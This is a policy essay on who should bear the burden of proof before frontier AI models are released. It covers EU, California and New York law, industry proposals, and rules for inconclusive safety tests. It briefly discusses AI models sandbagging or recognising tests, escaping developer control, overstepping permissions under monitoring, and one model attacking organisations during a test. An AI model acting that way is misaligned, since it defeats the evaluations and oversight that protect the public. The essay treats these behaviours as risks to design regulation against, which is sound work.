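A government could hold that veto, since a company cannot choose or dismiss its regulator. Lawmakers who create such a power also have to decide which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws about the most capable models, but none requires a developer to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it. Several American proposals from that autumn would give the government more power to intervene, but they differ on who would have to prove what.

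### Why the developer should have to prove safety

The developer knows far more about its model than anyone else, because it has the training data, the versions without safety training, and the records of how the model behaved when staff used it. A regulator that had to prove danger would have to get this evidence from the company with the most reason to withhold it. American courts sometimes excuse a party from proving facts that only its opponent knows. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

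The burden of proof also affects how much a developer wants to know. Suppose release is worth $100 million and a $2 million test has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would stop it. If the state has to prove danger and is unlikely to find it without the developer's help, running the test costs the developer $12 million on average. If the developer has to prove safety and passing the test would be enough, testing earns it $88 million on average and not testing earns nothing. American chemical companies faced the first set of incentives until 2016 and had little reason to volunteer data.

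The developer also receives the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. And only the developer can make the model easier to check, for example by training it in ways that keep its written reasoning informative. A developer benefits from doing this if it must prove that its model is safe, but not if inconclusive evidence counts in favor of release.

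Proving that a model is safe is separate from deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. Under this division, a developer could bear the whole burden of proof without having helped to write the standard.

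### Why the state should have to prove danger

The main objection to requiring developers to prove safety is that the requirement amounts to a ban as long as nobody knows how to meet it. But how hard it is to meet depends on what the developer has to prove. A developer can often show that a small model adds little to what people can find with a search engine, but it is much harder to show that a highly capable model will never help with a cyberattack.

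Delay can also do harm, and officials may not give that harm enough weight. Everyone knows who approved a model that causes a disaster, but patients who die waiting for a treatment won't know that a model the regulator held back would have helped researchers find it two years sooner. Critics have made this complaint about the FDA for decades.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and reports the White House's warning that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. That warning is about the harm regulation could do, and it applies to the burden of proof only insofar as the burden causes delay. A quick review in which the developer bears the burden could delay a release less than a long investigation in which the state bears it.

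A large company can also afford a burden that would ruin a small one. If a safety case costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but their models may still be dangerous. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges this in its findings and suggests that smaller developers' models may need further legislation in future.

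The argument from information mainly supports a burden of production, which is a duty to provide evidence. If the problem is that the regulator can't see the evidence, the law could require the developer to hand everything over and still leave the state to prove danger. The argument from incentives gives a stronger reason to make the developer prove safety, because a developer that profits from doubt and only has to hand over its results can comply by running few tests.

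### An FDA for AI?

Many people who want developers to bear the burden have drug approval in mind. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants or refuses a licence partly based on the results. They found four ways a simple version of this system fits the most advanced AI badly.

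One difficulty with approving AI models the way drugs are approved is defining the product. A tablet contains the same molecule years after approval, but a developer may retrain a model, change its filters or give it new tools every few weeks, and its customers can adapt it further. A regulator could not keep up if every change needed a new approval, but if no changes did, the model on sale might soon have little in common with the one approved.

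Regulators also don't know what kinds of harm to look for. A drug trial can miss a rare side effect, but doctors have a good idea of which organs to monitor. For AI there may be no sensible way to list the possible harms or attach probabilities to them, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. A bad drug mostly injures those who take it, whereas an AI model can injure people who have never used it. Even a trial can therefore harm bystanders who haven't consented to it, such as the organisations that Claude Mythos 5 attacked during a test.

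Finally, responsibility for an AI model is spread over many companies. One may train the model, another host it, and a third build it into a product that a fourth uses. A drug application, by contrast, comes from one company, which controls the manufacturing and the label.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They think governments could learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests before designing it. Their objections seem stronger against copying the drug trial than against placing the burden of proof on developers. Aircraft manufacturers also bear this burden, and they meet it with engineering analysis as well as tests. If anything, the danger to bystanders is a reason to require more proof before release.

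Whether lawmakers compare AI models to aircraft or to drugs also affects how they think about mistakes. Excessive caution about a new airliner mostly costs money, because people can fly in the old ones, while excessive caution about a new drug can lead to deaths. Which comparison suits an AI model depends on what people would use it for and how good existing models are.

### The law in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers can follow it or show in another way that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

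The code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to set its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. The detailed measures allow it to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because testing may not have revealed everything the model can do. If it can't determine that the risks are acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model.

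An inconclusive assessment therefore isn't enough for release under the code. But the developer writes the criteria and judges its own evidence, so a developer with lax criteria could release a model on a weak case. The main check is that the developer has to send a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, justifying its conclusion and describing what would invalidate it. It doesn't need the office's agreement to go ahead.

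The Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can request information, evaluate a model itself, and tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can require measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", which is a much lower standard than proof that the model is dangerous. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The weakness is that the model can be on sale while the Commission gathers its evidence.

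### The law in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write and follow their own protocols for managing catastrophic risk (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). They must also publish the protocols, and a report with each new model. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Damage from separate incidents is not combined, so a hundred separate $50 million attacks would not meet the damage threshold, even though they would total $5 billion.

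SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk that a model has to stay below. If a company's protocol allows release after an inconclusive test, the company can release the model without breaking the law. If the company has promised to withhold any model whose dangerous abilities it can't rule out, releasing such a model is a violation. This makes a careful promise legally riskier than a vague one. A company can change its protocol if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

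Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that only the Attorney General can enforce the duties in SB 53, by suing for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The state has to prove that the company broke its protocol, failed to report something or made a misleading statement. Proof that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself, and the law gives no official the power to block a release.

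*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach on the grounds that acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave society exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own protections while it generates evidence for later policy. This is a reasonable way to learn, but in the meantime it does nothing about a model whose developer has faithfully followed a poor protocol.

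New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state would still have had to prove a violation in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, the law will require developers to publish and follow safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

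| | Must the developer prove safety? | Must it give its reasoning? | What must officials show to intervene? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Only to itself, under its own criteria | Yes, to the AI Office | "Serious and substantiated concern" to require risk reduction |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, in published protocols and summaries | A breach of the law or of the company's own protocol |
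| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, much as in California | Much the same as in California |

Britain has no comparable law. The House of Commons committee lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of any power to halt deployment. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only with companies' cooperation. If its assessment of a model differed from the developer's, the developer would not be obliged to act.

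### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported. By October it was showing lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico obtained. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the procedure:

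- Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess the company and its models. The company may pay them if this doesn't affect their independence.
- An evaluator who finds that a model could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, or do at least $1 billion in damage, has 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The harm has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
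- The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to stop the release.

No other federal body could suspend the model. The government thus bears the burden of proof, and if the judge is unsure, the company can release the model. Going through a court protects a company from an official who wants to punish it for an unrelated reason, which is a danger with any power to block products. But the evaluator's duty to report depends on finding a risk. An evaluator who ran out of time, or suspected that the model was underperforming on purpose, might have nothing to report.

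Much depends on what the government would have to prove. If it had to show that the model would probably cause a catastrophe, the judge would allow a release with a 40% chance of one. That makes sense only if a false clearance is no worse than a false hold. If the government had to show only that the model had some potential to cause one, almost any model that can write software might qualify. A better bill would specify the probability to be proved, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe within a year. The judge could then apply the ordinary civil standard to that claim, and the law would still reflect how bad a catastrophe would be.

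Dario Amodei's November essay goes further than the reported bill in some ways. Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits differ in kind from the other four because they can apply without anyone first proving that a particular model is dangerous.

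Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Under liability, the injured person has to prove fault after the event. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay, and the damage from a catastrophe might easily exceed that.

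### Proposals that ask more of developers

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

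A power to request proof gives the developer a burden of production, meaning it must supply evidence. The developer also bears the burden of proof if the secretary can block the model when that evidence is unconvincing, but not if the secretary must first show that the developer's steps were unreasonable. "Reasonable steps" also describes the developer's conduct rather than the model's safety. A developer could take every step that experts recommend and still have a dangerous model, because the experts don't yet know enough.

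Senator Maria Cantwell's principles include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to an October report, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). In its September letter, the coalition also asked for standards set by the government rather than the companies. Unlike the Senate draft, the letter supported keeping states' right to add their own rules.

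The most detailed plan for government standards is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author or sponsor. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The plan draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards matched the risk.

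This would take the choice of standard away from developers, which neither SB 53 nor the EU code does. But the framework leaves open who has to prove which level a model belongs to, and a developer could fully comply with the rules for a level that was too low, as Boeing did with MCAS. One solution would be to put every new model at the highest level until its developer showed that a lower one was enough.

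The framework also doesn't mention a power to stop a release. It relies partly on penalties. In its section on defence AI, these apply to companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. A company can't knowingly conceal the result of a test it never ran. The penalty for reckless disregard could still apply to that company, but only if there was a warning sign.

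OpenAI has moved towards placing the burden of proof on developers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before release, and to support joint action by companies on the pace of development. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits, set using Pachocki's measure, on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would wait at the limit until it could show that its safeguards were adequate.

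The proposal therefore has a clear default, but someone must judge the companies' safeguards. Companies that judged each other might be too lenient, since each would want the same treatment in return, or too strict, since each would gain from a rival's delay. An agreement among companies also binds only those that sign it.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
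| Anthropic's draft bill | The government, that the model could cause a catastrophe | The release goes ahead |
| Senate draft | The developer, on request, that it is taking reasonable steps | Depends on who then bears the burden of proof |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The developer, that its safeguards match the hazard level | Not specified |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | The developer, that its safeguards are adequate | The developer waits |

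### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The plaintiffs bear the burden in these disputes, although they know less about the models than any other party. They also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under its main unfair-competition statute to have lost money or property. If the case continues long enough, they could demand internal documents, which would partly correct the imbalance in information.

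The leaders' warnings are useful evidence because companies rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own products in court filings or to investors. But a warning that AI in general might be catastrophic doesn't show that continuing to train a particular model is an unfair business practice. The companies will presumably argue that the risk depends on how they manage it, as Amodei does in his essay.

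A request for a temporary order would resemble a release decision more closely than the trial would. American courts deciding such requests consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much a mistake would harm each side. A judge who took the risk of catastrophe seriously could in principle grant the order on a fairly weak case. But a judge would probably hesitate to halt an industry under a consumer-protection statute, and might reasonably think the decision belonged to Congress.

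### Approval before anyone knows how to judge safety

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to the usual way of putting the burden on developers, in which a company must argue convincingly that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if outside auditors aren't convinced. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. He expects auditors would let dangerous models through and companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

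An auditor's approval can do harm if it makes people less cautious. Suppose that without audits, other precautions would prevent half of the harm from unsafe models. Auditors under pressure reject 40% of the unsafe models, but because people trust the audits, the other precautions now prevent only a fifth of the harm from the rest. Total harm falls by only 4%. If the auditors rejected 90% of the unsafe models, it would fall by 84%, even with the same loss of caution.

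The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a doubt similar to Westover's about an OpenAI blueprint for federal law. It argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist and would take years to build.

A defender of safety cases can reply that ignorance ought to have the opposite effect. If no company can make a convincing case, and a company without one has to halt, then honest auditors would reject every dangerous model. Westover's prediction therefore depends on auditors giving in, which lawmakers could make less likely by having a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. They could also require auditors to publish their reasons and allow a single refusal to stop a release. The reply works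 better for weaker models, because a developer can sometimes show that a model lacks a dangerous ability without having to show that the model would never use it.

A rule that refused every leading model would come under enormous political pressure, and auditors might find it easier to lower their standard than to keep refusing. Westover would prefer limits that require less interpretation. His suggestions include barring companies from using AI models made in the past six months for AI research and capping the computing power they use for that research. An inspector can check a model's age without deciding whether the model is safe. But age is a poor guide to danger, so the age rule would also hold back harmless models and eventually allow dangerous ones.

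Westover also points out that blocking releases does nothing about a model stolen from the developer before release, and that a company may not be able to stop as quickly as it expects once danger is close. Both problems would remain even if the auditors did their job well. They are reasons to regulate security and the pace of research too, though Westover still wants governments to consider the risk of each deployment. Lawmakers could impose a simple limit on pace now and also require a safety case for each release, so that the limit would still provide some protection if the auditors made a bad decision.

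## What should follow an inconclusive verdict

Companies and governments both need a rule for evidence that shows neither safety nor danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a regulator could then demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. None of these settles who can use the model in the meantime. A decision-maker has five main options:

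- count the result as a pass
- count it as a fail
- assume the model has the dangerous ability and add the matching safeguards
- keep testing until a deadline
- release the model to a few users, with monitoring and a date for review

### Counting doubt as a pass or a fail

Suppose a board tolerates at most a 1% success rate on a harmful task and wants 95% confidence. In a test of 50 attempts, three or more successes are a fail and anything less is inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 2% fails only about 8% of the time. If the board releases every model that testers haven't shown to be dangerous, it releases this one about 92% of the time. If it instead holds every model that testers haven't shown to be safe, it releases none, because even zero successes in 50 attempts isn't enough for a pass.

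The table adds larger tests and a safer model, with a true rate of 0.1%.

| Attempts | True rate | Chance of release if doubt counts as a pass | Chance of release if doubt counts as a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| 299 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 299 | 2% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 15% | Under 0.01% |

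The default matters most when the test is weak. After 1,000 attempts, the two rules lead to almost identical decisions about the safer model and to different decisions about the dangerous one only 15% of the time.

Which default is better depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false hold, and every model is one of the two in the table. With 50 attempts, counting doubt as a fail does less harm on average if more than about 1.1% of models are dangerous. With 299 attempts, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, because the rule then holds back only a quarter of the safer models. Counting doubt as a pass might therefore suit a minor update to a model that people have used safely for a year, but it is much harder to defend for a model more capable than any before it.

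How far an inconclusive verdict should shift the board's estimate of the risk depends on the size of the test. Suppose the board starts at even odds between the two models and learns only that the verdict was inconclusive. After 50 attempts, it should put the chance that it has the dangerous model at 48%, since both models nearly always get that verdict. After 299 attempts the chance is 70%, and after 1,000 it is 98%, because the safer model almost always passes a test that long. (A board that knows the number of successes should use that instead.)

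The same effect appears when firearms examiners compare marks on two spent cartridge cases to judge whether one gun fired both. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons. The examiners answered "inconclusive" for 36% of the pairs from different guns and 6% of the pairs from the same gun, so that answer was evidence of a defendant's innocence.

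### What each default rewards

If an inconclusive result counts as a pass, developers benefit from weak testing. The developer of the 2% model raises its chance of release from 61% to 98% by running ten attempts instead of 299. An honest developer might do this simply because it is short of time. An outside evaluator whom the developer pays also has a reason to be vague, because an inconclusive report lets the developer go ahead without the evaluator having to call the model safe.

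If an inconclusive result counts as a fail, a bigger test benefits the developer of a safer model but not the developer of a dangerous one, which is the incentive a regulator should want. But this rule also lets an evaluator block any model by never reaching a conclusion, and an official who fears blame for a disaster may do this without quite intending to.

Error rates don't expose such an evaluator. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that a method which always answers "inconclusive" makes no errors and is useless. *How to make better forensic decisions* objects that the third option gives an examiner two cut-off points instead of one, and that the examiner fails to decide the cases that fall between them. An evaluator who moves the two points further apart makes fewer mistakes but settles fewer cases. Some examiners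 in the cartridge study often answered "inconclusive" for pairs from different guns, while others rarely or never did.

Leaving inconclusive answers out of the statistics makes this worse. Guyll and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which examiners correctly separated 65% of the pairs from different guns, wrongly matched 1%, and were inconclusive about 34%. Without the inconclusive answers, the examiners appear to have been right 99% of the time.

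Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing how often a method gives each of the three answers when the truth is known, and checking separately whether the examiner followed the method. A regulator could do this for AI by secretly including models of known ability among those an evaluator judges. If the evaluator returned inconclusive verdicts on the harmless models as often as on the dangerous ones, those verdicts would carry no information, and the regulator could look for a better evaluator.

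### Rules for the third verdict

Engineers use the same three verdicts when they check whether telecoms equipment follows a standard. In a glossary from ETSI, a European standards body, a pass requires evidence that the equipment conforms, and "inconclusive" is for results that support neither a pass nor a fail. ETSI (2021) specifies a language for writing such tests, in which a fail overrides an inconclusive verdict and an inconclusive verdict overrides a pass, whatever order they come in within a run. Faults in the test system and runs that exceed their time limit get a separate verdict, "error", which test writers can't assign and no other verdict can override.

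The ranking transfers well to release decisions. Under it, a model that passes its biology tests but gets an inconclusive result on hacking has an inconclusive result overall. The separate label for errors also transfers well, and would fit the cybersecurity evaluation that UK AISI staff accidentally made impossible to solve. But under ETSI's rules, earlier results don't count toward the verdict of a new run, so a developer could repeat a small test until it passed. A release rule should instead combine the results of new and old attempts and set a stopping point in advance.

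Recent tests of AI agents use similar rules. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), verified harm still counts if the run later crashes, and missing evidence can't establish safety. In *AgentS4D* (2026), the testers list the signs of unsafe behaviour before each run. If none appears, they call the run safe if the records are complete enough to support that verdict, and inconclusive if they aren't. An agent's failure to finish its task doesn't prove that it behaved safely or unsafely. *BenchShield* (2026) treats an inconclusive verdict as a limit of the evidence, not a finding about the agent, and uses it to find gaps in the test's coverage.

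Denise Case's *Operational Identity* (2026) proposes a stricter version, for auditing whether a record system follows its own declared rules about which records refer to the same thing. An "indeterminate" verdict has the same standing as no examination at all, and gives no support to a claim that the system conforms. Privacy, security and trade secrets often cause that verdict. If auditors reported it together with passes, a system that nobody could examine would look like one that had passed. The same rule should apply to AI developers. A company may have good reasons to withhold evidence from an assessor, but it shouldn't then announce that the assessor found no problem.

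Case also requires auditors to repeat a successful audit when the history of changes to the records grows, even if the records and the mechanism under audit are the same, because the added history can reveal a conflict among records that had already passed. For an AI model, the equivalent of added history is a better scaffold. If someone publishes a scaffold that makes models much better at hacking, a model's earlier pass on hacking should lapse even though its weights are the same.

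*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes programs, called checkers, that inspect work done by AI agents. A checker may decline to judge only if it was called incorrectly or if one of its own reference files is missing or unreadable. If the agent hands in an empty or garbled file, the checker must still give a verdict. An unreadable file can therefore lead to a rejection or to no verdict, depending on who was supposed to supply it, which the system's author declares before the run.

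They wrote the rule down after getting it wrong. Twenty-four of their checkers had been returning no verdict on empty or malformed work. When they tried the checkers on 233 deliberately damaged pieces of work, 84 got no verdict and were left out of the error rate, which made it look perfect. Another checker, meant to catch invented legal citations, passed one because it searched only for the kinds of citation in its reference list and so never examined the fake.

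Only part of this rule applies to AI evaluations. If a developer withholds logs, or supplies a model with its filters switched on when the evaluator needs them off, the doubt this creates should count against the developer. If the evaluator's own equipment breaks, the evaluator should repeat the test promptly. But these programs check files against stated conditions and can nearly always reach an answer, while a safety evaluator can do everything properly and still not know. Banning inconclusive verdicts would only make evaluators guess. A better rule would let the evaluator return "inconclusive" but require it to state the cause, the result so far and what evidence would settle the question.

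### Assuming the higher risk level

If the safeguards are good enough, the board may not need to know which model it has. Suppose all 50 attempts fail, which puts the model's success rate below 7.1% at 97.5% confidence. Testers then send 59 attacks at the filters. If the filters block them all, they miss fewer than 6.1% of attacks at the same confidence. If both bounds hold, fewer than 0.43% of attempts succeed against the model and filters together, and the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%. That meets the board's standard with 109 attempts instead of 299. Even if two of the 50 attempts had succeeded, the combined bound would be about 0.83%.

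Multiplying the two bounds assumes that attacks which work on the model are no more likely than others to get past the filters. But the same disguise might work against both. The filter tests should therefore include the attacks that came closest to working on the model.

The main error this response causes is adding an unnecessary safeguard to a harmless model. It also rewards developers for building filters early. However, the original question can then stay open for a long time, as it has with OpenAI's biology precaution.

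### Testing until a deadline

Further testing makes sense when more data can resolve the doubt, but someone has to decide what happens if time runs out. Suppose the deadline arrives after 150 of the planned 299 attempts, none of which succeeded. If the board releases the model on that record, a model exactly at the 1% limit has a 22% chance of being released, instead of 5% under the full test. Developers who know this have a reason to start testing late. If the board holds the model instead, a slow evaluator can delay its release indefinitely.

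If the deadline passes without a decision, holding the model back is the safer default, provided that slow evaluators lose money for the delay, as the EPA does when it refunds a chemical company's fee. A release rule could also let the developer bring in a second approved evaluator, as long as the board sees both sets of results.

A deadline also makes sense only if testing could plausibly produce an answer by then. Kaur calculates that if a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 100,000, a test of 100,000 prompts would produce no harmful responses 37% of the time. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends that the developer say openly that clean results from a test of any feasible size can't settle the matter, and name the other evidence it relies on. The board should then stop asking for more prompts and choose another response to the inconclusive verdict.

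### Releasing to a few users

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work on limited release. Solaiman described release as a gradient, from keeping a model entirely private to publishing everything. Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface that the developer can monitor and cut off. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then offering access through an interface, and releasing the weights only once people understand the model's safety better.

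Having fewer users doesn't by itself justify releasing a riskier model. Releasing it to a random tenth of users might cut both the harm and the benefit tenfold. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false hold, the largest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe would still be 1%. If the developer instead picks users who would account for a tenth of the benefit but only a hundredth of the harm, the limit rises to about 9%. A limited release can therefore justify accepting more risk mostly because the developer can vet and monitor the users.

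When a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, limiting access to a random tenth of users can reduce the risk by much less than 90%. Suppose ten people want to misuse a model that gives them a 2% chance of success per attempt, and each would make 100 attempts. With a full release, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. With access for a random tenth of users, the chance would still be about 60%.

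The evidence a developer gets from a limited release depends on who the users are. If monitors detect no case of the model overstepping its permissions in 3,000 tasks, and they would catch every case, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so in less than about 0.1% of similar tasks. If the monitors catch only half of such cases, the bound is about 0.2%. But a hundred vetted security teams are unlikely to ask for help with a pathogen, so their clean record is almost no evidence about biological misuse.

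Access should also end by default on the review date unless the developer presents the results it promised, which gives the developer a reason to collect them. If access continued until somebody objected, the developer would gain from every delay, as the makers of Makena did. *MAIAM* would have regulators instead of developers run the tiers of access, which would also stop a company from widening access whenever a rival launched something.

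### Matching the response to the doubt

| Cause of doubt | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Too few attempts or tasks | Hold the model and keep testing, up to a fixed maximum |
| Poor elicitation, or evidence the developer could supply but hasn't | Count it as a fail until the developer fixes it |
| Broken test equipment | Discard the result and repeat the test |
| A test that models have outgrown | Assume the higher risk level while testers build a harder test |
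| A model that may have recognised the test or underperformed | Assume it has the ability, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour in tests |
| Faults that may appear only in ordinary use | Release to a few monitored users, with a date for review |

The fifth row is the hardest. If the board is worried about criminals using the model, assuming that the model can hack is enough, provided the filters are good. But if the board is worried that the model itself would misuse its access, filters on users' requests don't help, and a limited release would give the model a chance to do so. In that case, the board should keep the model contained until it has better evidence.

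Limited release is also the wrong response when the harm can't be undone. A developer can cut off a user's access within minutes, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon that the user has already read. Monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm before the damage happens, so for irreversible harm the filter has to stop the answer before it reaches the user. If nobody has shown that the filter works, the developer shouldn't release the model even to a small group, unless it has strong independent reasons to trust every user in that group.

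A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so it can't release them on a trial basis. It should keep them private while the verdict is inconclusive.
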